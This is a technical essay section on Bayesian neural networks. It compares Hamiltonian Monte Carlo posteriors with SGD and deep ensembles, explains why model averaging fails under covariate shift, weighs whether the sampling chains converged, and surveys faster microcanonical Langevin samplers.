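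The proof works for each input separately, so it also covers inputs unlike the training data. But it averages over true weights drawn from the prior, so another method can do better for a particular set of true weights.

As Cheng and colleagues put it, the guarantee needs a well-specified prior, a well-specified likelihood and exact inference. The fruit example gave settings A (colour) and B (shape) equal prior probability. If colour is the real guide in 90% of such problems, that prior is wrong, and the correct probability that a red, long fruit is an apple is 0.886. The model average still gives 0.5 and has an expected log loss of 0.69, compared with 0.48 for setting A alone. A training method that tends to find A would beat exact Bayesian inference with the wrong prior.

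A wrong likelihood can do similar damage, as in Minka's example of the three circles.

### A near-exact posterior for a real network

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a surface whose height is the total loss. The sampler gives the ball a random push and follows its motion in many small steps, each using the gradient on all the training data. It then accepts or rejects the end point as the next draw, with a probability that corrects for the errors from taking finite steps. The draws form a chain, which, if run long enough, spends time in each region of weight space in proportion to the region's posterior probability.

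In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram, Hoffman and Wilson (2021) applied this to networks that people might use in practice. Their main image classifier was a ResNet-20 with about 270,000 weights, trained separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also used small regression networks and a recurrent network that classifies film reviews.

On CIFAR-10, each draw took about 70,000 gradient steps. The three chains of 290 draws, including the first 50 discarded from each, took about 60 million passes through the training data, compared with at most a few hundred for ordinary training. The computation ran on 512 of Google's specialised processors. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) still calls the method the gold standard, but highly impractical because of the computation it requires.

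The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were as follows. The corrupted images have added noise, blur and similar damage.

| Method | Ordinary test images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single network, SGD | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Diagonal Gaussian, variational | 86.5% | 75.4% |

On ordinary images, the near-exact average beat every other method in the table, and its log loss was lower than that of SGD or an ensemble. The diagonal Gaussian improved on SGD by about half as much. Wilson's argument predicts this ranking, with the full average first, a poor Gaussian in between, and the point mass last.

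This comparison favours the posterior, though, because none of the methods used data augmentation, which does not fit easily into Bayes' rule. Wenzel and colleagues had trained a similar ResNet-20 with augmentation, and SGD beat the sampled posterior at T = 1 by four points. The sampled posteriors in the two experiments are within 1.5 points of each other, whereas the SGD networks are almost nine points apart. The experiments differ in other ways, but most of the reversal seems to come from augmentation improving SGD. Ordinary training with augmented images would still produce a more accurate ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 than 60 million passes of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

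The same study found little sign of a cold posterior effect. For the film reviews, T = 1 was about the best temperature for accuracy and log loss, and at that temperature the posterior beat both SGD and a deep ensemble. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' sampler on images, cooling helped only with data augmentation.

### Why the average fails on shifted inputs

On corrupted images, the sampled posterior only tied with a single SGD network and was six points behind an ensemble. It did much worse on some kinds of corruption than the averages in the table suggest. On heavily pixelated images, for example, the posterior was 44% accurate, while a MAP network was 69% accurate.

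*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) found the same with smaller networks and identified a cause. In its simplest example, the training images are handwritten digits, and the pixels near the corners are black in every image. Black pixels have the value zero, so the weights that multiply them never affect the training loss. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior is exactly their prior. A MAP estimate sets them to zero, because only the penalty on large weights affects them.

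Suppose that 100 such pixels have a brightness of 0.5 at test time, and that the prior for each weight has variance 1. In a draw from the posterior, the total input to each hidden unit changes by a random amount with variance 100 × 0.5² = 25, or a standard deviation of 5. In the MAP network it does not change. Averaging over draws doesn't cancel the disturbance, because ReLU units set negative inputs to zero but pass positive ones through. A unit whose input would have been zero now outputs 2.0 on average. The disturbances do cancel in a model that is linear in its weights, so its average prediction equals the MAP prediction.

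When a weighted sum of the inputs is the same in every training example, the data cannot constrain the matching combination of first-layer weights, so that combination keeps its prior distribution. A pixel that is black in every training image is a special case. In convolutional networks, the same holds for weighted sums within the small patches that each filter sees.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this by finding the directions in which the training images vary most and least. Along the directions of least variation, the sampled weights followed the prior almost exactly, and the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise to test images along the 50 directions of least variation badly hurt the Bayesian average but not the MAP network. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the Bayesian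 average was more sensitive to noise than the MAP network only along the directions the theory predicted.

The account also explains which corruptions do harm. The Bayesian average did badly on noise, which breaks the regularities of the training images, but was competitive on rotated or shifted digits, which mostly preserve them. On foggy or brightened digits, a convolutional network with a Laplace prior did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise, hurt on other corruptions, and made little difference on average.

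These results are consistent with the optimality proof, which holds for every input, but they mean that the prior is wrong. Under an independent Gaussian prior, the weight of a corner pixel is as likely to be large as any other, which is implausible for handwritten digits. Minka's circles example failed because no hypothesis was right. Here the model does contain weights that cope with corruption, as the MAP estimate shows, but the posterior keeps many others that the training data cannot rule out.

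Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues therefore tried a prior with less variance in the directions where the training inputs vary little. For the first layer it is a Gaussian with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. This prior uses the training images but not their labels. It improved the sampled posterior on most corruptions and made it competitive with deep ensembles, but on images with altered contrast the posterior average was still worse than a MAP network.

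Approximate methods partly avoid the failure because they are inaccurate. A deep ensemble averages near-MAP networks, so its unconstrained weights are close to zero. SWAG stays near weights that SGD visits. A diagonal Gaussian should share the problem for black pixels, where the loss is flat in each weight separately. But if a regularity is spread over many pixels, each weight affects the fit to the training images, so its Gaussian is narrow. In the earlier regression with 1,000 weights and 100 observations, the diagonal Gaussian gave each weight a variance of about 0.01, while the exact posterior kept a variance of 1 in the 999 directions that the data did not constrain. The smaller variance was an error because the prior was right, but it probably protects the predictions when the prior is wrong in those directions, which would help explain why the diagonal Gaussian did better than Hamiltonian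 Monte Carlo on corrupted images.

### Did the chains reach the posterior?

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has argued that the 2021 study did not sample the posterior. Bushnaq holds that networks generalise because their architecture gives simple functions vastly more weight settings than complicated ones. An exact posterior would give more weight to the large regions occupied by simple functions, so it should predict at least as well as SGD. Bushnaq read the study as finding that the sampled posterior generalised worse than SGD, and inferred that the sampler had gone wrong, with its chains giving too much weight to small peaks, whose functions generalise poorly.

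The accuracy figures don't support that reading for ordinary test data, where the sampled posterior was 6.2 points more accurate than SGD, as Bushnaq's theory predicts. On corrupted images it was 0.1 points less accurate than SGD, well within the variation between runs. It did clearly worse than a MAP network on some corruptions, such as pixelation, and clearly worse than a deep ensemble on average. So the finding that Bushnaq set out to explain appears only under distribution shift. The unconstrained weights explain it there without any fault in the sampler, because the exact posterior for the weight on a pixel that is always black in training is just the prior.

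Bushnaq's doubts about convergence are better founded. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues checked their chains with R-hat, a standard diagnostic that compares the spread of the pooled draws from all chains with the average spread within each chain. R-hat is 1 when pooling adds no spread, and larger when the chains are in different places. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% of those on film reviews. It was also low for most individual weights, but very large for some, enough to show that "the chains are sampling from different distributions in weight space".

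The danger is that the chains hardly ever jump between regions, which would give small peaks far too much weight. If three chains are stuck in separate regions that hold 98%, 1% and 1% of the posterior probability, the pooled draws give each region a third. Bushnaq fears the same result for a different reason, suggesting that the chains may jump rapidly from one region to another instead of staying longer in the bigger ones. The accept-or-reject step rules this out for a chain that has converged. If one region holds 90% of the probability and another 10%, a chain that leaves the small one on 45% of its steps must leave the large one on only 5%, so it still spends 90% of its time in the large one.

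### Is it enough to mix among functions?

The defence of the study is that predictions depend on the weights only through the function they compute. One can group all the settings that compute the same function f and write the model average as

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, f) p(f | D)

where p(f | D) is the total posterior probability of those settings. A chain therefore needs the right proportions of functions and does not have to visit every setting that produces them. Two chains at copies of the same network, with the hidden units in a different order, would have a terrible R-hat for their weights and identical predictions. Large values for some weights are thus no proof of bad predictions.

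The size of a region still matters in this formula because it affects p(f | D). Comparing chains can reveal that a sampler has failed, as it does on shifted data, but agreement between chains can't show that the proportions are right, since all of them might be missing the same large region.

In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) counted how often the study's three released CIFAR-10 chains all predicted the same label. The chains agreed on 90% of ordinary test images but on fewer than 60% for some corruptions. To see how much of this disagreement came from the limited number of draws, the researchers built artificial chains by resampling the draws of one real chain. The artificial chains agreed on more than 94% of images under every corruption they tried. Resampling understates the noise within a chain because it treats successive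 draws as if they were independent, but the difference seems too large for that to explain. The three real chains evidently cover different functions, and more chains would probably have found others.

So the reply to Bushnaq mostly holds for ordinary test images, but not for corrupted ones, where the exact posterior's accuracy could be noticeably above or below 70.9%.

Smaller networks allow a more direct check, because samplers can converge on them. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) started each sampler's four chains from different MAP estimates. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, converged. Two newer samplers mixed slowly, and the paper does not claim that they converged fully. On a network with 752 weights, the log loss was 2.48 for NUTS and 2.48 and 2.49 for the other two. *Dirichlet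 Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports that changes which improved convergence among the weights made no appreciable difference to predictions. In a small example in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), combining Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs from ten random starts did not help explore more peaks. All three papers suggest that poor mixing among weights often does little harm, at least in small networks.

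Good sampling does not fix the posterior's poor predictions under distribution shift in small networks either. Sharma and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small regression networks, sampling only the weights that were largest in a trained network and fixing the rest at their MAP values. As they sampled more of the weights, predictions on ordinary test data improved and then levelled off. When the test data came from a range of inputs left out of training, predictions improved at first and then got worse, so fixing most of the weights worked better than sampling them all.

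### Faster samplers

Since 2025, a group based mainly in Munich and Berkeley has greatly reduced the computation needed for sampling. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) train a deep ensemble and then start one chain from each member. Their sampler keeps the weights moving at a constant speed while the gradient and random noise change their direction. It omits the accept-or-reject step, which would require smaller steps as the number of weights grows, and relies on a small enough step size to limit the error.

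Each chain needs 120,000 gradient calculations, compared with about 1.1 million for NUTS. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, training the ensemble took 5.7 minutes and sampling took another 5.4, while NUTS took 48 minutes. The new sampler's log loss was slightly lower than that of NUTS on all six regression datasets, and much lower than the plain ensemble's.

On pictures of clothing, with a convolutional network of about 62,000 weights, the method gave these results:

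| Method | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 89.0% | 0.361 |
| Single chain | 91.9% | 0.225 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.8% | 0.227 |
| Ensemble of chains | 92.5% | 0.216 |

A single chain, started from one trained network, did as well as the whole ensemble. Exploring thoroughly around one peak helped as much here as visiting several peaks, although Gaussians around a single network usually didn't match ensembles. There was little gain for film reviews with a small attention-based network trained from scratch, where all four methods were between 71.4% and 71.8% accurate and the ensemble of chains had the same log loss as the plain ensemble.

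These chains still need the gradient on all the data at every step. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, used the gradient on a small batch instead. They prove that this biases the sampler when the gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others, as it is here. They reduce the bias by rescaling each weight's gradient by its estimated noise. They also reject steps with unusually large numerical error, and without those rejections, sampling large networks failed completely.

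With a ResNet-18 of 11 million weights on CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble reached 90.0% accuracy and a log loss of 0.303, while the new method reached 91.4% and 0.260. An older small-batch sampler, which repeatedly raises and lowers its step size, did about as well, with 91.4% and 0.258. On a vision transformer with 22 million weights, accuracy rose only from 76.9% to 77.3%, but the log loss fell from 0.986 to 0.771. Sampling also did better than an ensemble on a small language model with 11 million weights, at every step size tried.

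Other results for small-batch samplers are mixed. In *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) observe that these samplers tend to produce draws that are too alike, and that deep ensembles usually beat them when training time is no concern. They address this by writing each weight matrix as a product of several matrices during sampling, which makes the chain move further between draws. Starting the chains from separately trained networks is another way to add variety, so the two sets of results are compatible.

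The new samplers make the advantage over ordinary training on familiar data more credible, because it now appears in networks 40 to 80 times larger than the ResNet-20 used in 2021. They do less to resolve the dispute over mixing. Sommer, Diao and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains, so their draws do not come from the exact posterior. Both versions also rely mostly on the initial ensemble to find different peaks, then weight every chain equally. If the regions around those starting points hold very unequal amounts of posterior probability, the average still gives too much weight to the regions with the least.
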